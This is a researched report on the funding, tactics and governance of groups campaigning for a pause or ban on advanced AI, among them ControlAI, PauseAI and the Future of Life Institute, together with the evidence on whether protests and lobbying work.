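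The donors to ControlAI, which wants an international ban on superintelligence, are harder to identify. Its *About Us* page describes two bodies, a nonprofit company in Britain and a 501(c)(4) in the United States, but names no donors to either. US law does not require the 501(c)(4) to name its donors.

German law requires more disclosure from organisations that want to lobby there. ControlAI registered with the Bundestag (2026), the German parliament, and declared between €110,001 and €120,000 in gifts for February to December 2025. It named one donor, Secure Future Research, whose unrestricted gift fell in the same range, so it supplied all or nearly all the money. The entry does not show where Secure Future Research got its funds.

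The declaration probably covers only the American body, because it gives a Washington address and the sum is too small to pay the nine people on ControlAI's team page. The sum would pay about one or two employees, which matches ControlAI's account that it had roughly one member of staff on its work in Congress for five months.

ControlAI is asking for far more than PauseAI Global. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour estimate in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* that ControlAI would have about a 10 percent chance of achieving an international ban with $50 million a year, and about 30 percent with $500 million. These are their own judgements, and all three have an interest in the answer. By their figures, the first $50 million a year would add about 10 percentage points and the next $450 million only about 20 more, so the case for giving early is much stronger than the case for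 giving late.

Stop AI uses civil disobedience, such as blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices. SFF's list shows no grants to Stop AI or ControlAI. This does not rule out SFF money, because PauseAI US received speculation grants and is not on the list either.

### What the groups have done with the money

The groups' own counts mostly measure access to politicians. Miotti and colleagues report that ControlAI's staff have met lawmakers more than 300 times and that 120 lawmakers, 110 of them in Britain, publicly support its campaign. In Canada, one employee with no policy experience briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year and helped bring about several parliamentary hearings on AI risk. ControlAI sets numerical targets so that new staff can tell whether they are succeeding. It also tracks what lawmakers do after its briefings, and in Britain it has recorded 21 public statements from them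 about extinction risk or preventing superintelligence.

PauseAI US focuses more on ordinary constituents. It has founded more than 50 local groups in 25 states, held 194 meetings with lawmakers and prompted more than 5,000 calls and emails, according to its donation page, *PauseAI US*. By November 2024 its organising director, Felix De Simone, had met with only 16 congressional offices, and he found that many had never heard of the risk of losing control of AI. His meetings could therefore be useful even if the office rejected a pause, though the number of meetings doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind.

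PauseAI Global trains organisers and runs campaigns across countries. Twelve of its national groups took part in a campaign around an AI summit in India, and supporters sent thousands of emails to representatives in 14 countries. A volunteer, Didier Coeurnelle, proposed and paid for its February 2026 training conference in Brussels, which about 80 people attended. Eight members of the European Parliament attended a public event held there after the conference. The German chapter has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag and collected signatures from 152 professors for a statement on red lines for AI.

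PauseAI UK helped organise a march of about 300 people in London that month, which it calls the largest AI protest in the world. Pull the Plug, which campaigns against AI's existing harms, brought about half the marchers, so PauseAI's own turnout was closer to 150, about three times that of its largest protest a year earlier.

The chapter's work in Parliament is better documented. In August 2025 more than 60 British politicians signed its open letter to Demis Hassabis, which accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. In December the chapter proposed and helped organise a debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall, where members of Parliament can discuss a subject without voting on it. It sent a memo to every member beforehand and drafted some of the speeches. Several of the letter's signatories spoke in the debate. This is a lot of access for a group that costs £100,000 a year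 to run, though the debate could not change the law.

PauseAI UK also suggests that the letter may have changed Google's behaviour. Google had not given the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it, but it gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro a couple of months after the letter. The timing fits, and the letter was about this kind of commitment. But Google may have planned the access anyway, and the accompanying press coverage could have had the same effect with fewer signatures.

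## Why did these donors pay for public pressure, and how strong is their case?

Jaan Tallinn paid for AI safety research for more than a decade before he decided that it would not be finished in time. Most of the other donors who have explained their reasons start from the same judgement, but they have chosen different tactics. By 2024, the pause groups' donors wanted protests and a halt. Tallinn turned first to lobbyists, and to mass persuasion only in 2026.

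### The donors' reasons

Tallinn became interested in AI risk through the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom he met in 2009. He told the physicist Steve Hsu in late April 2026 that he at first supported a few small groups and tried to make the subject respectable in universities. By April 2023 he wanted governments to cap the computing power used to train new models, according to Semafor's *Co-founder of Skype invested in hot AI startups but thinks he failed*. He had led Anthropic's first funding round and thought the company more careful than its rivals, but he considered its models too risky.

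That November he described his earlier giving as support for people who did the AI companies' safety homework for them. Bordelon quoted him as saying it was becoming clear that "their research is not going to be there in time". He said he would keep funding research but concentrate on regulation, educating lawmakers and perhaps hiring lobbyists.

Tallinn's published priorities fit that plan. They include certification of data centres, liability laws, labelling requirements and a global off-switch for AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives these priorities to its Recommenders as a guide, which they can ignore. One critic told Tallinn that such measures would put little pressure on companies and suggested funding local coalitions against new data centres. Tallinn agreed that the list badly needed an update.

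By the time he spoke to Hsu, he had changed tactics again. He said his work on legislators "hasn't gone far with this US administration", so he was turning towards public demand for rules, which would make it easier for politicians to act. His grants don't clearly reflect the change. In SFF's 2026 Main Round, only about 3 percent of his money went to groups that mainly campaign in public, though Recommenders evaluated the applications and he may have changed his mind too late to affect the grants.

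FLI, where Tallinn is a board member, went through a similar change. He told Hsu that FLI had debated the 2023 pause letter internally, and that it limited the proposed pause to six months partly to make it obvious that no pause would happen without governments. By his account, the companies' refusal to pause was useful to FLI, but he was speaking three years later, and some of this may be hindsight.

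FLI also had a practical reason to look beyond lobbying. It spent $180,000 on lobbying Congress in 2023, and its spokesperson complained to Bordelon that technology companies were spending far more to stop regulation. The law caps FLI's lobbying spending, so it can't outspend them, but the cap does not cover general advertising.

Buterin shares the fear. He wrote in November 2023 that AI could become "the new apex species on the planet". But he did not set out to pay for mass campaigns. FLI was planning research grants when he gave it his coins in 2021, and he has since warned against large political spending.

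Greg Colbourn chose to fund public pressure. Commenting on the appeal by PauseAI US (2024), he wrote that humanity would survive the next five to ten years only if such groups won a global moratorium, and that "there's no point being rich when the world ends." He thought researchers had not made even theoretical progress on controlling superintelligence, and he was disappointed that the big funders still concentrated on them.

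Michael Dickens, another donor who favours the pause groups, made a more cautious case in *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024). He wrote that he had neglected existential risk for emotional reasons and now ranked it above animal welfare and global priorities research. He thought it disturbingly likely that researchers would not solve alignment before superintelligence arrived, and he considered advocacy for regulation to pause or slow AI the most promising alternative. He needed to believe only that advocacy was a better use of his next donation, not that everything else would fail, as Colbourn's case required.

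### The shared argument

None of these donors has written the argument out in full, but their reasons fit together as four steps:

1. Companies may build AI that humans can't control within a few years, before researchers know how to control it.
2. The companies will not stop unless governments make them.
3. Politicians will act if enough voters demand it.
4. Funders spend little on reaching voters, so the next dollar does more there than in research or expert policy work.

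The argument also depends on money being able to turn voters' unease into a political demand before it is too late, an assumption the donors rarely state.

### How much time is there?

Tallinn told Hsu that dangerous AI was probably years rather than decades away, but that he was highly uncertain. He mostly defers to *AI 2027*, whose writers he has funded. His view therefore doesn't independently support their forecast, though he may well have funded them because he found their reasoning convincing.

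If time is short, the case for relying on research alone is weaker, but so is the case for building a movement, which also takes time. Maxime Fournes, who leads PauseAI Global, is more than 80 percent confident that with ten times the resources he could build a large, effective movement in under two years. The Tea Party, the American conservative movement, offers some support for that timetable. It held its first big day of rallies in April 2009 and helped Republicans win the House of Representatives 19 months later. However, it had a major party to work through and a sympathetic television network, and the pause groups have neither.

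Short timelines also favour spending money now over investing it. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025) reports that Tallinn gave $51 million in 2024, more than he had pledged. His pledge was the value of 20,000 ether at the year's lowest price of $2,100, or $42 million. Much of his remaining wealth is in start-ups. He has acknowledged that his policy of investing in AI companies and giving away the proceeds works poorly if time is very short, because he can't easily sell the shares.

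A pause is meant to give researchers more time, and it would achieve little if nobody had paid to train them. A donor who accepts that time is short therefore has a reason to fund public pressure alongside research, but not to stop funding research.

### Will the companies stop?

Tallinn thinks AI companies are in a race that none can leave on its own, because any company that slowed down would fall behind. He told Hsu that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind once hoped to build a comfortable lead and then use it to work on safety. That plan stopped working when OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI appeared, because talent and ideas moved between companies and none stayed far ahead.

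By April 2026 Tallinn had found one serious counterexample, Anthropic's decision to delay the release of its Claude Mythos model against its commercial interest. He also noted that Hassabis and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in Davos that January for some kind of slowdown.

Neither example weakens the donors' argument much. A company that delays a release can keep training its next model, and an executive who wants everyone to slow down may still refuse to go first. Such executives have a reason to welcome a rule that binds their competitors.

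The rule may not have to come from public pressure. Governments restricted human cloning without a mass movement, and Tallinn cites cloning as proof that societies can decline a profitable technology. PauseAI's leaders accept the example but reply that companies and governments have much more to gain from AI, so officials need a stronger push. Tallinn is less certain, and told Hsu that strong enough conviction among either the elite or the public would probably suffice.

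### Do politicians follow voters?

At PauseAI's conference in Brussels in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with the campaigners but asked for more public support. The organisers tell the story because it matches their theory that a good briefing can convince a politician who still does nothing because none of her voters has raised the subject.

Experiments give this theory some support. In *Call Your Legislator*, Bergan and Cole (2015) randomly chose which Michigan legislators would get phone calls from constituents about a bill. The calls made legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to support it. But this was a state bill, and a member of Congress who votes on AI will also hear from some of the world's richest companies. The number of messages matters too. PauseAI US has prompted more than 5,000 calls and emails since it began, which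 would average fewer than ten per member of Congress even if all of them had gone there.

The best-known evidence on protests comes from the Tea Party rallies of April 2009. In *Do Political Protests Matter?*, Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013) compared places where it rained that day with similar places where it stayed dry. Rain kept people at home but should not otherwise have affected an election 19 months later. They estimated that each additional protester led to 7 to 14 more Republican votes, and that members of Congress from districts with large rallies voted more conservatively.

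At the higher figure, the 300 people who marched in London in February 2026 would produce 4,200 votes, or six to seven in each of Britain's 650 constituencies. Even that is generous, because Tea Party protesters had a party to vote for, while no major British party offers a pause. The estimate also includes the work of local groups that the Tea Party rallies launched, which continued until the election. The finding therefore fits PauseAI's emphasis on local chapters better than it fits a single march.

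*Agenda Seeding* (Wasow 2020) studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percent. Protests in which the protesters used violence had the opposite effect and probably moved between 1.5 and 7.9 percent of white voters towards the Republicans in 1968. Nonviolent protest worked best when police or vigilantes attacked the marchers, because reporters covered the attacks and showed who was in the wrong. AI campaigners have no comparable injustice for reporters to cover.

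AI campaigners have an advantage that civil rights marchers lacked, since most people already agree with them. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023), a survey of 2,444 Americans taken soon after FLI's pause letter, estimated that 51 percent supported a pause on some AI research and 25 percent opposed it. YouGov tried several other wordings of the question and found 58 to 61 percent support. In a poll of 2,000 American adults that FLI released in October 2025, 64 percent wanted no superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or none at all.

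But people hold these views without much urgency. Tallinn told Hsu that people in the West say AI is bad when asked about it, but don't mention AI when asked what is bad. He thought this was starting to change. Politicians have less to fear from an opinion that doesn't decide anyone's vote. California's SB 1047 had majority support in several polls and passed both houses of the legislature in 2024, but the governor vetoed it.

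### Can campaigners raise the demand?

Advertising alone probably changes little. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 randomised experiments on American campaign advertisements with about 34,000 people. The average advertisement moved a candidate's rating by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Views on AI may be easier to change than views on presidential candidates, because fewer people have taken sides. But FLI already has majority support, so it mainly needs people to care more, which the experiments did not measure.

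Campaigners disagree about what their message should be. PauseAI US accepts supporters with any reason for wanting a pause, including artists worried about copyright and actors worried about digital copies of themselves. FLI's advertisements are about work and children. Tallinn is among those who want campaigners to say what they are actually worried about. He fears that governments could solve related problems without reducing the risk of extinction.

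One large study suggests that Tallinn's approach loses less support than its critics fear. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people. Participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its present harms or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about present harms. Participants still cared much more about present harms, which is a good reason for FLI to begin with them. The experiments measured reactions to headlines rather than lasting changes or political action, so they don't show which message would bring more people to a march.

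### What does the next dollar buy?

The simplest case for giving to campaigners is that few other donors do. If each doubling of the money spent on an approach adds the same amount of good, the value of the next dollar is *w*/*x*, where *w* is the importance of the approach and *x* is the amount already spent on it. If funders spend $1 billion on research and $20 million on public pressure, a donor could think research is 40 times as important and still do more good by giving to the campaigners, because research already gets 50 times as much money.

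The gap may have grown. In April 2026 Tallinn guessed that the world spent less than $1 billion a year on AI safety, but Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026.

The formula fails if a movement has to reach a certain size before anyone notices it. The first few million dollars would then do almost nothing, so public pressure could be neglected and still be a poor use of money for a donor who can't give enough to reach that size. PauseAI's leaders partly accept this. They want to have organisers in place before a crisis, so that they can turn a sudden surge of public interest into political change. Paying for that capacity is something like buying insurance, and it may look like a waste in every year without a crisis.

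In *How Cost Effective Are AI Safety YouTubers?*, Abramovitch and Chen (2025) estimated each channel's value for money by multiplying the minutes people spent watching it by weights for the quality of the audience and the message, then dividing by the cost. The result helps a donor choose between two video makers, but not between a video maker and a laboratory, since nobody knows how many minutes of viewing it takes to change a law.

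ControlAI estimates that $50 million a year would buy about a 10 percent chance of an international ban. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the campaign lasts three years, and so costs $150 million, and that a ban would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe from 20 percent to 10 percent. A 10 percent chance of that cut lowers the expected risk by one percentage point. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution was about the same size, at $160 million, so on these assumptions the campaign is better value for money unless Resolution's research cuts the risk by more than about one point.

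The weakest number is ControlAI's 10 percent. No earlier campaign is similar enough to check it against. The result changes in direct proportion to it:

| Chance of a ban that $150 million adds | Cut in the risk of catastrophe | Cost of each 0.1-point cut |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 1 point | $15 million |
| 3 percentage points | 0.3 points | $50 million |
| 1 percentage point | 0.1 points | $150 million |
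| 0.1 percentage points | 0.01 points | $1.5 billion |

The evidence on protests and lobbying does not favour any one of these rows. Ten percentage points looks high for a treaty that would need both the United States and China, and one point is easier to defend. But nobody has shown that a $160 million research grant cuts the risk by even a tenth of a point. The comparison supports giving campaigners a fair share of the field's money while the uncertainty lasts, but not Colbourn's stronger claim that only a moratorium can work.

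The table also leaves out the harm a campaign could do. If a campaign made a ban three percentage points more likely by winning voters but two points less likely by turning one party against it, the net gain would be one point, and the donor would be in the third row rather than the second. If the loss were larger than the gain, the campaign would make a ban less likely.

### Could public pressure backfire?

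A reader of the PauseAI US appeal worried that public advocacy would polarise the debate. Once a cause is associated with one party, the other has a reason to oppose it whatever the evidence. PauseAI US replied that it works with both parties and would keep the same message whoever was in office.

Tactics affect this risk. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments in which people read about protesters who blocked roads, damaged property or behaved more moderately. The extreme actions reduced support for the movement in all six experiments and for its cause in five. PauseAI Global tries to avoid such a loss of support by forbidding violence, refusing to ally with groups that use it, and keeping the right to stop a chapter from using its name. These rules can't stop a politician or an industry super PAC from making AI a partisan issue. FLI's alliance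 of Sanders and Bannon protects better against that, as long as it survives their disagreement about what to do.

Another worry is that protests and other campaigning could make officials and companies less willing to meet anyone in the field, including researchers who share the protesters' fears. Holly Elmore expects her group's demand for a halt to help the moderates instead, an outcome that scholars of social movements call the radical flank effect.

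*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments with 2,772 people. A radical group increased support for a moderate group in the same movement, but only when its tactics were radical; a radical agenda had no such effect. This is real evidence that radical groups can help moderate ones, but it doesn't quite support the version of that claim that PauseAI US needs, because PauseAI US combines a radical demand with peaceful, lawful tactics. Stop AI's blockades are closer to the tactics that helped moderate groups, but they are also closer to those that reduced support for protesters in the experiments by Feinberg and colleagues.

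A study outside the laboratory supports the same conclusion. For *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024), Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. The rise is small, and the study had no comparison group, so something else that week could have caused it.

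The campaigners have kept their own access to lawmakers. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US found congressional offices more receptive to the risk of losing control of AI than he had expected, and occasionally even to a pause. Less is known about the campaigners' access to AI companies. Tallinn told Hsu that he remains on good terms with most of the companies' leaders, but he is also one of their investors, so protesters can't expect the same reception.

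Critics also say that a pause is too blunt to become law. It would need a definition of the models it covers, a way to detect secret training and the agreement of rival powers. PauseAI's leaders answer that a movement needs one clear demand, and that the voters it organises can help pass any serious safety rule. As a small example, they cite Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI Act through Parliament. After the Brussels conference, he suggested extending the code of practice for general-purpose AI to set conditional limits on developing models above certain levels of capability. This is milder than a pause and much easier to draft, but so far it is only a suggestion.

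The nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s is a larger precedent. It made a similarly blunt demand, that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons. About a million people marched for it in New York in June 1982, and the House passed a non-binding resolution the next year. The freeze never became a treaty, but in 1987 the two governments agreed to destroy a class of missiles. Historians disagree about how much credit the marchers deserve, because Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power by then and wanted an agreement for his own reasons. It was also easier for freeze campaigners to persuade the public than it is for AI campaigners, since most people had seen pictures of Hiroshima.

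## How much say do the donors have over the campaigns?

Vitalik Buterin supplied most of the money behind FLI's campaigns, but he has no power to stop them. He raised his concerns with FLI privately several times, then objected publicly in March 2026, and FLI continued the campaigns. Jaan Tallinn has given FLI far less, but he has a vote on its board. The pause groups have no endowment, so their donors can influence them by declining to give again.

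### Buterin's break with FLI

When Buterin gave FLI his coins in 2021, its staff showed him a plan that covered biological, nuclear and AI risks, along with work to promote peace and help people find out what is true. In a post on X on 13 March 2026, he wrote that FLI had since made cultural and political action its main method. *Shiba Inu’s shib created a $1 billion AI war chest* reports that, according to his post, FLI explained the change by saying that AI as capable as people was approaching fast and that somebody had to counter the large AI companies' lobbying budgets. Anthony Aguirre, who runs FLI, has also argued that only the US government could have restrained the companies.

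The accounts support Buterin more on the amount of campaigning than on its share of the budget. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) reported spending about $1.9 million on media and outreach in 2024, or 11 percent of its $17 million total. That tripled to $5.8 million in 2025, but was only 13 percent of that year's total. Grants grew from 49 to 58 percent of spending, and some may have paid for campaigns too. FLI also kept part of the broader plan, running a project on AI's effects on biological and nuclear security until May 2026.

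Buterin was more worried that coordinated politics backed by large pools of money could have unintended results, including solutions that are "both authoritarian and fragile". His example was FLI's work on biological threats. As he describes it, FLI mainly wants AI models and the machines that make biological material to block dangerous requests. He thinks people will get around such safeguards, for instance by retraining a model.

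Buterin thinks this could lead to much harsher measures. Safeguards are easiest to remove from open models, which anyone can download and alter, so a government that relies on safeguards has a reason to ban open models. A few companies would then control the strongest AI, and the government might help a trusted company dominate the rest of the world. Such approaches "make the rest of the world your enemy", he wrote in a passage quoted in Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires?* He also expects governments to exempt their security agencies from any restrictions, although he considers those agencies a source of the danger. He would rather develop open-source defences, such as secure hardware and systems that detect pandemics, according to MEXC.

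This is a good argument against relying on safeguards alone. It is weaker against FLI's main demand, because a ban on superintelligence would bind every company, including the trusted one. But a ban would also have to cover open models, and officials would have to monitor the chips used to train them, so Buterin's concern about authoritarian enforcement still applies. The secure hardware and pandemic detection in his own plan would limit the damage from some attacks, but they would not keep a company from losing control of its AI, which is what FLI most wants to prevent.

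Buterin still approved of some of FLI's work. He praised the Pro-Human AI Declaration, published nine days earlier, for uniting conservatives, progressives and libertarians, and he welcomed FLI's research on how to avoid concentrating power. FLI did not immediately reply when the news site CoinDesk asked about his post.

### Why he could not change FLI's course

A donor who wants lasting influence can restrict a gift to a stated purpose, pay it in instalments or ask for a board seat. Buterin gave unconditionally and all at once. The Future of Life Institute says he has "no formal or informal role in our decision-making".

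He had little reason to ask for more. He expected the coins to raise $10 million to $25 million, which would have lasted 7 to 17 months at FLI's 2024 rate of spending. FLI would then have had to ask him or someone else for more money and explain why its plans had changed. The coins raised about $500 million, so FLI never had to do this.

FLI says the endowment guarantees its independence, and it is right that no company or rich supporter can end a campaign by threatening to stop giving. But that independence also means almost nobody outside FLI can correct its mistakes. Its five directors are the people who founded it in 2014, and two of them are married to each other. Auditors check the accounts, and tax authorities and state attorneys general can act if a charity misuses its money, but none of them judges whether an advertising campaign is wise. PauseAI France has to persuade its members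 to renew each year, and FLI could get some of the same discipline by appointing outside directors or publishing evaluations of its campaigns.

Buterin's only remaining way to pressure FLI was therefore public criticism, which had no visible effect. Six months after his post, FLI held its Pro-Human Assembly in Washington.

### Tallinn's vote and his investments

The older version of FLI's finances page named Tallinn as the only exception to FLI's rule that donors do not influence its positions. The page now describes him as "one of five directors", all bound by the same conflict-of-interest rules, and says that "no other donor" influences FLI's positions, which still implies, more gently, that he does.

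The Future of Life Institute has also changed how it describes the board. On the old page, it said that the directors and staff decided policy positions together. It now says that staff develop the positions and the directors make sure they fit FLI's mission. If that is how FLI now works, Tallinn has less say over the details of a campaign than he used to. FLI also no longer needs his money, so his influence comes from his vote on the board.

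Tallinn's investments raise a separate problem. He led Anthropic's first funding round and was once an investor director of DeepMind, according to SCAI's *Jaan Tallinn* (2023), a profile published by a Singapore conference on AI. FLI refuses donations from companies trying to build human-level AI, naming Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI as examples, but its policy does not bar directors from owning shares in such companies.

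The Future of Life Institute's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2024) tells a director to disclose any interest that might affect their judgement. The director then leaves the meeting while the others decide whether there is a conflict. If they find one, the director also stays out of the final discussion and vote.

The examples in FLI's conflict-of-interest policy concern pay, employers and deals with companies that a director partly owns. They do not include public positions on AI regulation, but the policy defines a conflict broadly enough to cover a vote on whether to campaign against Anthropic. The policy treats a small holding through a mutual fund as too remote to matter, whereas an early investor's stake is a much more direct interest. The minutes must record any conflict a director discloses, but FLI does not have to publish them, so outsiders cannot tell whether Tallinn has ever left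 the room because of a conflict.

Tallinn, as an investor in Anthropic, has a financial reason to prefer rules that spare it. But he has funded PauseAI Global and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which both want a halt that would badly hurt the company. He says Anthropic would have raised its first money without him, and that he can give more when his investments do well. He accepts that investing in a company can look like approval of it.

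### How separate are the funders?

A campaign group that Coefficient Giving turns down can apply to both FLI and SFF. They are less separate than they look:

| Donor | Say over FLI | Say over SFF's grants | Stake in Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buterin | None | None | None known |
| Tallinn | One of five votes on the board | Decides how far to trust each Recommender and can adjust the results | Led the first funding round |
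| Moskovitz | None known | Probably the same, for the money he gives | Early investor |

FLI has paid for some of SFF's grants. Including SFF's 2026 award, up to 68 percent of the money PauseAI Global has received came from Tallinn or FLI, where he is a director. If PauseAI Global fell out with Tallinn, it could lose one major funder and have a critic on the board of another, FLI.

Under FLI's policy, a director who also serves another nonprofit does not have a conflict just because the two organizations share a funder. The rule is practical, because the field is so small that a stricter one would disqualify many of the people who know the subject. But it also means that directors don't have to step aside over a shared funder alone, even though this is one of the most common overlaps in the field.

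Still, the funders reach different decisions. SFF's Recommenders gave PauseAI US nothing in 2024, and FLI gave it $200,000 in 2026. Tallinn shares control of SFF's grants with the Recommenders, and in 2026 he and Moskovitz gave some applicants very different amounts.

Tallinn and Moskovitz both stand to gain or lose with Anthropic's share price, and so do the groups that rely on them. Bass (2026), a critic of the safety movement who posts on X, claims that Moskovitz's foundation holds more than $7.7 billion of Anthropic stock, up from $500 million about 16 months earlier. He concludes that its grantees need Anthropic to survive. The exact figures are his own, but the New York Times also expected Moskovitz's stake to be worth billions.

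Bass is right that a foundation with much of its wealth in one company may hesitate to support campaigns against that company. But he also treats alarm about AI as part of Anthropic's business model, and he includes the public warning from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. By that reasoning, a grantee helps Anthropic whether it defends the company or attacks it, so nothing a grantee says could prove Bass wrong.

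### The MisAnthropic Statement

A fairer test came in November 2026, when groups that depend on these donors had to decide whether to criticise Anthropic by name. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of warning that AI systems that build better ones could escape human control, while racing to build them first. It says the company uses its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

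According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), the Center for AI Safety made more specific charges in its announcement. It said that Anthropic had dropped its unilateral pause commitments from its safety policy in February, had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills, and was presenting self-improving AI to investors as a central advantage.

The site lists 92 signatories, including the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart, three Fields medallists, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Frank (2026), in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*, counted about 430 signatures by the evening of 19 November. That day more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco.

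An Anthropic spokesperson defended the company in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), an article about its wider split with the safety movement. Anthropic had tried to start "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful company could also succeed commercially, the spokesperson said, and it remained true to that vision. The statement explains the company's strategy but does not address the charges about lobbying and the weakened policy. Anthropic had told investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks. That warning is consistent with both the company's account of itself and its critics' complaint that it is building a technology it considers dangerous.

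Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said that some groups privately supported the statement but feared that signing would damage their relationships or cost them future funding. He helped lead the campaign, so he has an interest in making its support look larger than the list of signatories. His claim is also hard to check, because groups afraid to sign would probably also be afraid to explain why.

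Some people who relied on Anthropic's investors for funding signed despite such fears. Geoffrey Irving signed, though his research organisation, Resolution, had received $160 million from Coefficient Giving that year. Maxime Fournes of PauseAI Global signed soon after Tallinn and Moskovitz awarded the group $1.5 million. Nate Soares of MIRI, Holly Elmore of PauseAI US and Andrea Miotti, the head of ControlAI, also signed.

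But Irving and Fournes already had their grants. A group still waiting for a decision had more to lose, and the list doesn't show how many such groups stayed away. Nobody from Epoch AI or METR is on it either, but that is weak evidence of fear. Epoch AI makes no policy recommendations, and METR needs AI companies to cooperate so that it can test their models, so both have other reasons to stay neutral. Moskovitz has also said he fears Anthropic is moving too fast, so his grantees may have less to fear from him than they think.

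The list is also relevant to Tallinn's conflict of interest. Aguirre and Max Tegmark, now FLI's chair, both signed, and the statement came from an organisation whose board Tallinn belonged to in 2023. Tallinn is not among the 92 signatories. If he tried to protect his investment, he failed at both organisations. The signatures also partly answer Buterin, because FLI's leaders were publicly rejecting the company with the best claim to be the trusted one.

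### Are the campaigns a front for billionaires?

Since 2024, critics of the campaigns have argued that a few rich donors are buying the appearance of public concern. When POLITICO drew attention that year to a $660 million gift to FLI, FLI replied that the companies opposing regulation spent far more on lobbying.

In 2026 the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, made the much larger claim that groups backed by Anthropic had spent $6 billion supporting Democrats and left-wing causes, and that Anthropic's founders had pledged another $40 billion. In *The $43 Billion Machine*, its president, Buzzetti, called for scrutiny of their "front-group operations". The New York Post gave more exact figures from the report, with $5.9 billion spent and $37.8 billion pledged by a network centred on Coefficient Giving. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes these figures and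 calls them deceptive.

About 86 percent of that total is therefore unspent. The founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth, but that does not commit them to funding political campaigns, let alone groups that want to shut down their company. The value of the pledges also depends on Anthropic's share price. The company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading and, Nolan reports, had fallen closer to $1 trillion by 28 November.

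The $5.9 billion cannot all be for AI either. Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding from 2024 to 2026 total about $1.5 billion, including everything it expects to commit this year. Much of its giving has gone to causes such as global health and farm animal welfare.

The Post's summary puts donations to candidates, "dark money groups" and AI safety organisations at $611 million, about a tenth of the $6 billion spent. So the report's figures do not support the claim that all the money went to Democrats and left-wing causes. The figure of 99.8 percent Democrats covers only the candidates, who received an unstated part of the $611 million.

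This account fits FLI especially poorly. Coefficient Giving's $1.9 million is less than half a percent of what Buterin's coins raised, and FLI refuses Anthropic's money. As a charity, it cannot give to candidates of either party. Ben Cumming, its head of communications, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI was the only issue on which Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders were "fighting for the same thing".

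Other critics treat that alliance as part of the deception. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* describes Humans First, a group Joe Allen co-founded, as a fake grassroots movement meant to infiltrate the right. "EA" stands for effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that many AI safety donors and researchers came from. The article says that the real founders of Humans First are effective altruists who do not appear on its website, and points out that Tegmark invited Allen to meetings in Manhattan and New Orleans. If the first claim is true, Humans First has misled its supporters about who started it. The invitations show only that FLI was looking for conservative allies, which it has never hidden.

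The Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank, wrote in *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026) that Chinese state media and "foreign-billionaire dark money" were among the forces behind the campaigns. Foreign donors are important to the campaigns, since Tallinn is Estonian and Buterin is Canadian. But "dark" is a poor description of most of their giving, because SFF publishes each of Tallinn's grants and FLI names Buterin on its website.

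Some of the most vocal critics also have rich backers. Nathan Leamer, who told the Post that an "ecosystem" was pushing "AI doomerism", runs Build American AI. According to the newsletter Obsolete, the group is the sister organisation of Leading the Future, a super PAC funded by the AI industry. A marketing agency working for Build American AI offered influencers about $5,000 for each TikTok video that presented China's AI progress as a threat.

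Leading the Future had raised $75 million, including $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, according to The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against it. The couple's gift alone was more than FLI spent on its own activities in 2025. If rich donors are distorting the debate, they are doing so from both sides, though this does not excuse secrecy among the safety groups.

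The charge that the pause groups' grassroots support is manufactured raises two questions, whether the supporters are real and whether they know who pays. Most of the supporters are real. Volunteers do much of PauseAI's work, and polls found majority support for a pause before FLI had spent much on advertising. But the money comes overwhelmingly from a few rich people, and without it there would be fewer organisers, local groups and advertisements.

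Supporters can find out much more about that money at some groups than at others. PauseAI Global lists its main donors and the amounts they gave, so a volunteer can see that FLI paid for most of the group's early work. FLI names its main donor but has not published what happened to roughly $180 million that seems to have gone into donor-advised funds in 2022. ControlAI's supporters can find out the least, because its German filing lists a single donor and does not show where that donor's money comes from.

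## Did this money change the field's mix of tactics?

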